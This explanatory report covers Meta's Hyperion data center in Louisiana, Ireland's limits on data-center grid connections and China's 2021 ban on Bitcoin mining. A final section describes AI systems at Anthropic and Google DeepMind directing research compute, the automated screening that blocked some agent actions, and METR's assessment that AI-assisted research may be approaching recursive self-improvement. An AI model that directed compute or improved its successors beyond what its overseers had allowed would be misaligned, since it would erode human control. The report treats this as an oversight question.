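Meta is building Hyperion, its largest data center, on former farmland in Richland Parish, in northeastern Louisiana. (A parish is Louisiana's equivalent of a county.) State regulators approved a power supply for it about 19 months after the local utility first pitched the state to Meta. In Virginia, the Digital Gateway took three years to get a rezoning and then lost it. Louisiana moved faster partly because the state already owned the land, and because the governor, the utility and most of the regulators wanted the project.

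### Land, taxes and secrecy

The utility Entergy Louisiana approached Meta first. Larry Hand, a vice president of the company, said Meta was looking for a site in the South but not in Louisiana until Entergy asked what would change its mind. He is quoted in the transcript of an August 2025 meeting of the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025), the elected body that regulates the state's utilities. Entergy's executives made their pitch at their offices and over dinner, around the time Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024. Meta's representatives replied that the state would have to move fast, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025).

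Entergy had a financial reason to seek a large customer, because a regulated utility earns a return on the power plants it builds. The commission allows Entergy to earn about 9.5% on shareholders' money, though Hand says it usually earns less.

Louisiana bought the 2,250-acre site, known as Franklin Farm, in 2006, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. WIRED's *Louisiana hands Meta a tax break and power* (2025) reports that the state wanted the land for economic development and leased it to Meta. Meta also has an agreement to make payments in place of taxes.

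The largest known subsidy is a 20-year exemption from state and local sales tax on data center equipment. Blackridge Research's *Meta Secures Tax Incentives for $10 Billion Louisiana Data Center in US* puts the lost revenue at about $3.3 billion, which is the combined tax rate of 9.56% on some $35 billion of GPUs. That is $6.6 million for each of the 500 permanent jobs in the original plan. As in Virginia, the state might not have collected all of that money without the exemption.

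Richland Parish approved the tax breaks in July 2024 for Laidley LLC, a company then about four months old. The project's code name was Sucre, according to Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break*. Laidley belonged to Meta, but the public learned this only in November, from Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024). The official announcement followed on December 4.

Such secrecy is common. Reporters found that elected officials in Louisiana had signed at least 54 nondisclosure agreements, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Companies and officials say they need these agreements to protect business secrets and negotiate freely. Critics say the agreements give developers an advantage as they go from parish to parish looking for the best deal.

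Other Entergy customers still do not know what Meta will pay for electricity, because its contract with the utility is also confidential. Regulators read the contract but could not reveal its details, and consumer advocates failed to make Meta testify, according to AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions*. Groups that joined the case could read the contract if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

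### The vote on three gas plants

On October 30, 2024, before the public knew the customer's name, Entergy applied to build three gas-fired power plants with a total capacity of 2,262 megawatts. That equals a fifth of Entergy's existing supply in Louisiana, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Meta's Louisiana data center needs more than twice as much energy*. The Lens reported that the plants would cost $3.2 billion and a new transmission line $550 million, and that the data center would use twice as much power as New Orleans does on a hot summer day.

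Louisiana normally requires a utility to seek competing bids for new power. Hand said this would have added a year, and Meta wanted power quickly. Entergy instead used prices from a sister company's tender for turbines and related equipment, which had drawn three bidders. It sought bids from builders for only the third plant. Those bids were slightly higher than the contracts it had already signed for the other two, which is some evidence that it did not overpay. But a tender for gas turbines cannot show whether another source of power would have been cheaper.

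Entergy settled with the commission's staff on July 2, 2025, and Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association joined the settlement nine days later. An administrative law judge heard evidence that month, but the commission voted without waiting for her recommendation. Hand argued that Entergy would have asked the commission to approve the settlement whatever the judge recommended. Susan Miller, who represented two of the groups opposing the settlement, replied that the parties had signed it before the hearing, so the judge could have reviewed it without delaying the case.

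The commission approved the settlement by four votes to one on August 20, 2025 (Louisiana Public Service Commission, *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session*). That was 294 days after the application and two months ahead of schedule (RTO Insider, *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule*). Entergy had argued that a delay might send Meta to another state, according to a Citigroup analysis cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center*.

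Foster Campbell, the commissioner for the area, supported the plan for the jobs it would bring. He said that one nearby parish had lost 21% of its people in ten years and that most opponents did not live in the region. Many of the residents who spoke against the plan asked only for a delay until October, the original date. Davante Lewis, who cast the only vote against, praised the payments Entergy had secured from Meta but objected to building three plants for one customer without competitive bids.

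### The joint venture

Two months later, Meta put the campus into one of the joint ventures in which it holds only 20%. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80%, Meta (2025) announced on October 21. The venture would spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in cash.

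The venture borrowed most of the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025).

Meta will rent the finished campus for four years at a time. The first lease starts in June 2029, and four renewals would extend it to 20 years, according to findvalue23 in *Study*, an investment newsletter that draws on an S&P credit report. Leases for data centers this large usually last at least ten years, Bisnow reports. The bonds mature in 2049, according to AI CERTs, when the last renewal would end. Meta can first leave in 2033, 16 years before the bonds mature.

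Few investors would lend for 24 years against a four-year lease without further protection, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta may have to pay the difference. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $14 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $6 billion. If a cap limited the payment to less than that, the investors would bear the rest of the loss.

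This arrangement lets Meta keep the debt off its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, accepted that treatment but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a label for especially difficult judgments. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that the treatment is hard to reconcile with the risk bond investors thought they were taking.

### From 2 gigawatts to 5

Meta started enlarging the campus long before it was finished. By February 2026 it had bought about 1,400 acres next door, according to *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (Goldman, 2026). In March, Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants with over 5,200 megawatts of capacity, up to 2,500 megawatts of solar power and about 240 miles of transmission lines, according to *Louisiana's data center boom reaches new heights* (Rapides Parish Journal, 2026).

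The next table compares the original plan with the one Meta announced in July 2026. Most figures come from two state press releases by Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site* and *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The new acreage comes from KPEL, a local radio station, and the original computing power from Hand's testimony.

| | Original plan | July 2026 plan |
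|---|---|---|
| Land | 2,250 acres | more than 3,200 acres |
| Floor space | 4 million sq ft | nearly 10 million sq ft |
| Power for computing | about 2.2 GW | 5 GW |
| Announced cost | $10bn | more than $50bn |
| Construction jobs | 5,000 at peak | 7,500 |
| Permanent jobs | 500 or more | 1,000 |
| New gas plants | 3 | 10 |

The announced cost probably leaves out most of the computers. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects a capital cost of $78.2 billion by the end of 2029, when the campus would have only 2,064 megawatts of computing power.

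Five gigawatts is about what New York City uses on a winter day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026). IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) puts the campus's demand at about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. The ten gas plants would have a combined capacity of about 7.5 GW, roughly two-thirds of Entergy's total capacity in Louisiana when it applied for the first three.

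Regulators have approved only those three, so about 70% of the planned gas capacity still awaits approval. Meta announced the 5 GW campus five months before the commission was due to vote on its power supply. In April 2026, the commission voted 4–1 to speed up its review and decide in December, according to Louisiana Radio Network (2026). The faster process can again exempt Entergy from competitive bidding, The Center Square reported.

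Entergy has also helped write the commission's decisions. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in August that Entergy's Hand twice wrote or edited commissioners' motions, which supported projects by Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. Opponents have since asked a judge to stop the December 16 vote on the seven plants because they say the commission adopted the fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

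Epoch AI still listed Hyperion as under construction on November 27, 2026, nearly three years after Entergy's pitch. Hand expected the first plants to take three to four years to build, so they would start supplying power in 2028 or 2029, about five years after the pitch. The data center could open sooner on electricity from existing plants. The data center's 15-year power agreement expires in 2041, which implies a start in 2026.

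Other customers may have to pay for some of that interim supply. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, a 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas. In July, Walton (2026) reported the price as $1.8 billion in *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*. Entergy says that other industries also need the power and that it had forecast a shortage before Meta arrived. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, agrees that Entergy would eventually have needed more power, but says the size and timing of Meta's demand were the main causes of the near-term shortage.

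Meta agreed to cover $331 million of additional costs in a proposed settlement filed on December 4, according to *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026). By Entergy's estimate, Cottonwood would then add $3.60 a month to a typical household bill in its first year, instead of $7.27. Sisung expects this to fall to 84 cents after another new plant opens in late 2030. In 2025, Hand had told the commission that the original Meta project would raise or lower bills by a net of about a dollar a month. The two estimates cover different things, but households could pay more than an extra dollar a month during the campus's first years.

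### Who pays if Meta leaves

The contracts and the equipment they pay for last very different lengths of time. The end dates below assume that the leases start in June 2029 and the gas plants in 2028 or 2029.

| | Length | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first lease | 4 years | 2033 |
| Power agreement | 15 years | 2041 |
| Meta's guarantee to investors | 16 years | 2045 |
| Leases, if Meta renews every time | 20 years | 2049 |
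| Bonds | 24 years | 2049 |
| Gas plants | 30 years | 2058 or 2059 |

Under the power agreement, Meta's minimum bill covers the full annual cost of the three plants, including any construction overruns. If Meta ends the agreement early, it owes a termination fee based on the plants' originally projected cost. Sisung said the staff and Entergy had both wanted the fee to reflect the actual cost, but Entergy did not get that in its negotiations with Meta. If the plants cost 10% more than the $3.2 billion estimate, the fee would leave out about $320 million. Entergy's customers could have to pay that, unless regulators found that Entergy had spent it imprudently and made shareholders pay instead.

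The staff's lawyer, Dana Shelton, told commissioners that customers would face this gap only if the plants ran over budget and Meta also left early, and she hoped both were remote possibilities. Fifteen months later, one of the plants was already over budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026). If both happened, customers could still use or sell power from Entergy's plants, which Sisung thought made up for the risk.

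The fee also has value only if the company that owes it can pay. Miller said that Laidley, which signed the power agreement, had no money of its own. Hand said that Meta had guaranteed Laidley's obligations and that a New York law firm had confirmed the guarantee was enforceable. Miller objected that the firm's opinion was not in the record, so nobody else could examine it.

The joint venture made this dispute more important. Its holding company, Beignet Investor, registered in Delaware on the day of the commission's vote and is now Laidley's parent, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group. Earthjustice doubts that Meta's guarantee survived the change. A new owner would not normally cancel a guarantee, but the public cannot check the terms. If Meta stopped renting in 2033, Laidley could be left with about eight years of minimum electricity bills and no tenant. The commission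 declined opponents' request to investigate the new financing, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

Even if Meta stays until 2041, the three plants will be only about half paid for. At the original price, with the cost spread evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would still be unpaid. If Meta does not renew its contract, Entergy's other customers will take over the payments. Opponents say those customers will also pay for the $550 million transmission line once it is finished, whether or not Meta stays.

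Hand called the half-paid plants a "gift". He said that by 2041, about 27,000 megawatts of gas and steam plants in Entergy's region, which covers parts of four states, will be around 30 years old or more. Customers would get newer replacements at a discount, and he expected Meta to renew anyway. Opponents say that nobody knows what AI will need in 15 years, and that customers could be left with plants they don't need. When Lewis asked whether customers would have to pay if the plants were uneconomical by then, Sisung said it was possible but unlikely.

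Hand's argument is reasonable for three plants, since a utility of Entergy's size will have old ones to replace, but it is weaker for ten. If Meta left a campus served by 7.5 GW of new gas plants, Entergy would need to find other customers or retire much more of its old capacity at about the same time.

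## Two national limits on computing: Ireland's grid and China's ban on crypto mining

The ten gas plants Entergy plans for Hyperion would have a combined capacity of about 7.5 GW, roughly the peak demand of the whole island of Ireland. Because Ireland's grid is so small, data centers became a national issue early, and in 2021 the Irish regulator made it much harder to connect new ones but left existing contracts alone. In the same year, China ordered its Bitcoin miners, who also use a great deal of electricity, to shut down computers that were already running.

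### Ireland's limit on new connections

Most Irish data centers are around Dublin, where the grid used to have spare capacity. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by the national transmission grid operator, EirGrid, attributes that capacity mainly to two 400-kilovolt lines that reached the city from the west in the 1980s. The spare capacity let EirGrid sign up more than 2 GW of data centers without reinforcing the network much.

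By 2021, EirGrid was worried about the network and the supply of electricity. On its advice, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) issued new tests for data centers on November 23, 2021, according to an answer published by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2024). The grid companies had to consider whether a site was in a crowded part of the network, and whether it could generate its own power and cut its use on request. Capacity Media reported that the tests applied only to new connections without a signed contract.

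The CRU had said in June that a moratorium was not appropriate, according to *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, by the law firm William Fry. But under the November rules, a data center could get a connection offer only if connecting it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The firm says the result was a "de facto" moratorium.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the CSO, publishes data centers' metered electricity use for each year:

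| Year | Data centers' use | Growth | Share of all metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 GWh | – | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 GWh | 20% | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 GWh | 19% | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 GWh | 24% | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 GWh | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 GWh | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 10% | 22% |
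| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 10% | 23% |

These figures measure electricity actually used, so they are more reliable than most numbers about data centers. But they do not separate AI from other computing, and the CSO has to identify the data centers itself, partly by searching its records for the names of known operators.

Data centers' share of Ireland's electricity use kept rising under the limit, from 14% in 2021 to 23% in 2025. Their consumption grew 91% in those four years, while all other consumption grew 3%. By 2025 they used more electricity than Ireland's urban homes, which accounted for 18%.

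The main reason is that the limit did not apply to signed contracts. Data centers fill up gradually, so sites that were already connected could use more power without new approval. The CSO attributed the growth in 2022 both to existing sites using more power and to new ones joining the grid, according to Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*. Many of those new sites had presumably signed contracts before the limit, since a large connection takes years to build.

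Annual growth in data centers' electricity consumption slowed from 1,261 GWh in 2022 to 690 GWh in 2025. The limit may have slowed growth by reducing the number of new sites, but older sites may also have been approaching full capacity. Nobody has measured how fast consumption would have grown without the limit.

The contracts leave room for more growth. Data centers drew an average of about 0.87 GW in 2025, less than half of what they had under contract. According to the CRU, EirGrid forecast that, based on those contracts alone, data centers would use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of the country's electricity.

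That forecast may be too high. It would require 2 GW of connections to run at an average of about 83% of capacity. At the 50% that Smith and colleagues assume for American data centers, Irish data centers would use about 8.8 TWh, only 14% more than in 2025. EirGrid forecast 9.4 TWh for 2025, but the CSO later recorded 7.7 TWh, although the two may not count the same sites. Even so, Irish data centers could keep growing for years under the contracts they already have.

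### How Ireland reopened the grid

The CRU began consulting on a new policy in 2024 and published a draft in February 2025. By then, data centers had accounted for 85% of the growth in Irish electricity demand since 2015, according to the CRU's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025). The final policy followed on December 12, 2025. It lets new data centers connect if they help to supply the electricity they use:

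- **Generation or storage.** The site must match the maximum demand it requests with power plants or batteries, either on site or nearby, and sell their output in the wholesale market.
- **Renewable energy.** New renewable projects in Ireland must supply at least 80% of the site's annual demand. Developers have six years to get them running, and projects with past or present state support do not count.
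- **Location.** The grid companies must consider whether the particular site is in a constrained part of the network, instead of judging whole regions.

These tests apply to data centers above 10 MVA, or roughly 10 megawatts, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). A developer that requests 100 megawatts and expects to use half of that on average would need about 100 megawatts of generation or storage. It would need somewhat more if the grid companies counted only part of the equipment's capacity to allow for reliability. It would also need 350 GWh a year of new renewable electricity, the output of a wind farm of about 120 megawatts that averages a third of its capacity.

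Businesses and parts of the government pressed for the grid to be reopened to data centers. William Fry says a moratorium went against government policy. When the CRU, the regulator, first proposed limits in 2021, the enterprise department, DETE (2021), told it that the subject was an important issue for enterprise policy. The electricity industry association EAI (2021) wrote that data centers would "play a key role in industrial policy for generations to come". The CRU says it consulted extensively and held continuing talks with government departments before reaching its final decision.

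Developers were still interested. A survey the CRU requested from the grid companies found potential demand for 5.8 GW beyond the capacity already under contract, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). As in Texas, such interest is much weaker than a commitment, but it would roughly double Ireland's peak demand if all of it materialized.

O'Neill and Loughrey, lawyers who analyzed the decision, describe it as a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. The decision does little for Dublin, where a new data center must bring generation but the local grid has no room for it. Every generator adds to the surge of current that follows a short circuit, and in Dublin that surge is already close to or above what some circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid therefore cannot connect more generators to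 the area's lower-voltage transmission lines until it has built more 400-kilovolt lines. In May 2026, EirGrid still called greater Dublin "fully constrained".

EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 megawatts in each of the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas. The total of 150 to 300 megawatts is at most 5% of what developers say they want. Years of other work are already planned at many substations there, so EirGrid advises developers to expect new connections only from the mid-2030s. Ireland has reopened applications for data centers, but its grid is unlikely to serve many new ones for about a decade.

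EirGrid is also cautious because Irish data centers have cut their demand abruptly when the voltage dipped, the same problem that worries ERCOT in Texas. EirGrid warns that AI data centers, whose demand can swing up and down, could make the grid even less stable.

### China switches off its Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin mining is one of the few other kinds of computing that use electricity on a scale similar to AI's. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank to keep its accounts. Instead, computers around the world compete to record each new batch of transactions by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new bitcoins. More guesses give a miner a better chance of winning, so miners run large numbers of specialized machines day and night. The hashrate, the total number of guesses per second, measures how much mining is going on.

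Until 2021, China hosted more crypto mining than any other country, mostly in four provinces with plentiful electricity: Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) describes how the national government and all four provinces moved against mining within four weeks. On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a crackdown. Inner Mongolia announced its measures four days later. Xinjiang ordered miners at industrial plants to shut down on June 9, Yunnan said on June 12 that it would cut off miners' power, and Sichuan told electricity companies on June 18 to stop supplying them.

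China's share of the world's mining fell from 46% in April to effectively zero in July and August. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculated these shares from the internet addresses of miners in several large mining pools, where miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. These pools account for a little over a third of the world's mining.

The ban accelerated a decline in China's share of bitcoin mining that had already begun. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China had 75.5% of the world's mining in September 2019. That share had dropped by almost 30 percentage points before the government acted.

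George and colleagues measured the ban's effect on electricity use by comparing the four mining provinces with the rest of China before and after the ban, adjusting for weather and seasons. They estimate that the ban cut consumption by 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59% of China's total. That is an average of about 6.4 GW, more than the combined use of all the large users that ERCOT had observed operating in Texas by April 2026. At that rate, the ban saved as much electricity in about seven weeks as Ireland's data centers used in all of 2025.

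Consumption fell in three of the provinces but not in Sichuan. Miners there may have kept using small hydroelectric dams that the authorities could not easily monitor, and the province was slower than the others to enforce the ban.

### Where the machines went

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that worldwide Bitcoin mining fell 38% in June 2021. It reached its lowest point on June 27, at 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) per second. By December 21 it was back to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record of 248, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). The recovery took about six months from the low, or seven from the State Council committee's announcement.

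The table shows where the mining took place. The 2026 figures come from a separate estimate, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), so small differences from the Cambridge figures mean little.

| Share of world mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
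| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Trade records are better evidence that machines moved than countries' shares of global mining, because removing China's mining from the total raises every other country's share even if no machines move. George and colleagues found that, after the ban, American imports of mining machines grew 58% more than imports of similar electronics. The equipment went mainly to states that already had mining companies, such as Texas and Georgia.

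Electricity use in the five main American mining states then rose by about 2.4%. Much of the extra power came from old coal plants, which ran almost two hours longer a day. The researchers found that, over the next two years, the American increase offset 31% of the electricity China saved.

Mining recovered completely while only 31% of the electricity use came back, partly because the hashrate measures guesses, and newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. The 31% also leaves out miners who moved to countries other than the United States, although the researchers found no clear rise in electricity use in those countries. This evidence suggests that China's ban reduced the world's electricity use, but by less than it reduced China's.

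Kazakhstan had trouble with its new miners. After power shortages in late 2021, the government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered operations. By the third quarter of 2026, the country had dropped out of the world's top ten for crypto mining.

### Mining under the ban

The Cambridge data show no mining in China in August 2021 but 22% of the world's total in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The researchers think it more likely that many miners never stopped and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their locations over the summer, then became confident enough to connect through Chinese ones. If so, the drop to zero overstated how much mining the ban had stopped. Off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites also helped miners hide.

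Five years later, China is still the third-largest mining country. Its share was 14.1% in late 2025, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and 12.2% by the third quarter of 2026. That was about 115 exahashes per second, twice the world total on the lowest day of June 2021, although today's machines use much less electricity per guess.

Some of this mining uses electricity that would otherwise go to waste. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the province produces a lot of energy it cannot send elsewhere, and that new mining projects were under construction. The planning agency that issued the ban did not reply to Reuters' questions. However, Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang continues to reduce underground mining.

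### How far mining resembles AI

Mining machines were unusually easy to move. Even before the ban, miners moved them across China every year to follow cheap hydroelectric power. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% at the start of the rainy season to 61% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. Many miners keep their machines in containers, and they need only a modest internet connection because the machines transfer very little data. AI data centers depend on liquid cooling and fast fiber-optic links, so a company that lost its power supply could not move a campus like Abilene in the same way.

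A company with data centers in several countries can send users' requests to another site if it has spare capacity there, which is easier than moving a data center. The GPUs in AI data centers can also run many kinds of software, while most Bitcoin machines can do little except mine.

George and colleagues found an example of this in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people used to mine with GPUs. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a method that needs almost no computation, which ended all Ethereum mining at once. Mining of other currencies with the same chips jumped immediately. The researchers roughly estimate that this increase offset about 30% of the computing previously used to mine Ethereum. A rule against one use of AI chips might likewise shift some of them to other uses.

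Restricting AI computing would also face greater political obstacles than banning crypto mining did. China had already restricted cryptocurrency trading in 2017, and few other Chinese businesses relied on mining. Makers of mining machines, such as Bitmain, could keep selling abroad. Bitcoin's users lost little when China's miners disconnected, because the network makes its puzzles easier when fewer machines compete. Turning off Ireland's data centers would interrupt services that businesses and households use every day, and the Irish government wants the industry to grow. China's government is also building AI data centers of its own, so its ban on mining is weak evidence that it would shut those down.

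Meanwhile, electricity is shifting from crypto mining to AI. Bitcoin's price fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, and publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. They already have the land and power connections, and are replacing the machines. Ethan Vera, an executive at the mining services company Luxor, told Philpot that this has a drawback for the grid, because miners can switch off instantly when electricity is short, while the AI computers replacing them cannot yet do so.

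## Computing directed by AI systems inside the laboratories

Lenders, utilities and county boards influence how much computing power AI companies get. Researchers inside the laboratories have traditionally decided how to use it, choosing which experiments to run, how many chips to give each one and when to stop. During 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, handed some of these choices to their own models.

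Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

### Using compute and directing it

An AI system directs compute when its own decisions determine what the chips do next. Every AI system uses compute, but when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe, the chips work for a few seconds on a task that a person chose.

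If a researcher chooses three versions of an experiment and asks a model to write the code, the model uses compute, but the researcher directs that compute. The researcher might instead give the model a goal and 1,000 hours of GPU time. If the model picks the experiments, drops the unpromising ones and uses the remaining hours for better ideas, it is directing the compute, though the researcher still sets the budget and can withdraw it.

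AI systems direct only part of the laboratories' computing, because the laboratories also need chips to serve customers. The published figures mostly measure related quantities, such as how much research AI leads or how much code it changes without help.

### What Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 17). *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) gives the starting point as 1% in March.

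The rating scale comes from Epoch AI. As Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work. If that includes the 26% it led, people led roughly two-thirds of the work with Claude's help.

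Anthropic says Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured, so people still supervised the 26%, but they could not have approved each step. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened every action before an agent could carry it out. There were more than a billion actions that month, and it blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. Screening them all took more than 370 decisions a second, so software must have done nearly all of it.

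According to Infobae's account of a company securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model might overrate another model's contribution, and Anthropic has reasons to welcome a high number. It sells Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is campaigning for laboratories to slow down together because AI is starting to build AI. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

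Anthropic also disclosed that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Soni reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. People may have assigned Claude its safety projects, so the higher share doesn't show that Claude prefers them. But Anthropic can evidently separate the research that AI carries out from the rest, which is the first step toward measuring how much compute AI directs.

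### Google DeepMind's code and compute

People were much more involved at Google DeepMind, according to its figures from October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported. The laboratory's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated while humans remained involved. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

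DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things. Research includes choosing questions and interpreting results, which a count of code changes can miss. A routine bug fix may need no human help, while a change of research direction may need a great deal even if AI proposes it. The other 12% of DeepMind's code changes apparently needed neither steering nor a contribution from a person, which seems more autonomous than anything Anthropic reported, but those changes may have been the easiest ones.

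DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This meaning is much looser than Anthropic's and includes help that leaves people in charge. The October report covered only Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models, so AI's contribution may also have grown since.

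Kavukcuoglu has also said that AI agents already control part of the compute for developing the next generations of Gemini, and use it to run experiments. He said this on the laboratory's podcast on November 19, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. It is an unusually explicit statement that AI systems direct computing as well as use it. Google has not disclosed how much compute the agents control. Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory was still far from a full cycle in which AI develops successive generations alone, and that it did not intend to give up human supervision completely.

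Other measures could help fill the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the company's internal use of agents with the cost of its human labor, and tracks how many research experiments it runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. If spending on chips grew much faster than spending on salaries, that would suggest machines were doing more of the research, though it could also mean experiments had become larger.

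### Whether research has sped up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal performance data, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If Anthropic's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale and now improve by 20, AI assistance would account for about 8 of the extra 10 points.

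The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

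METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

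Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's judgment and argues that METR's findings fit what the laboratories had been saying for months. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures. Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His projection relies on only a few months of ratings, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

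### TasteVal and the reason to delegate

Laboratories have a reason to let a model choose experiments if it wastes less compute than a person would. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which measures this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The same coding agent runs them for every participant, so the results depend mainly on research judgment, often called "taste", rather than on programming skill.

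Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. At that ratio, a result that took the best expert 100 hours of chip time would take the model about 43.

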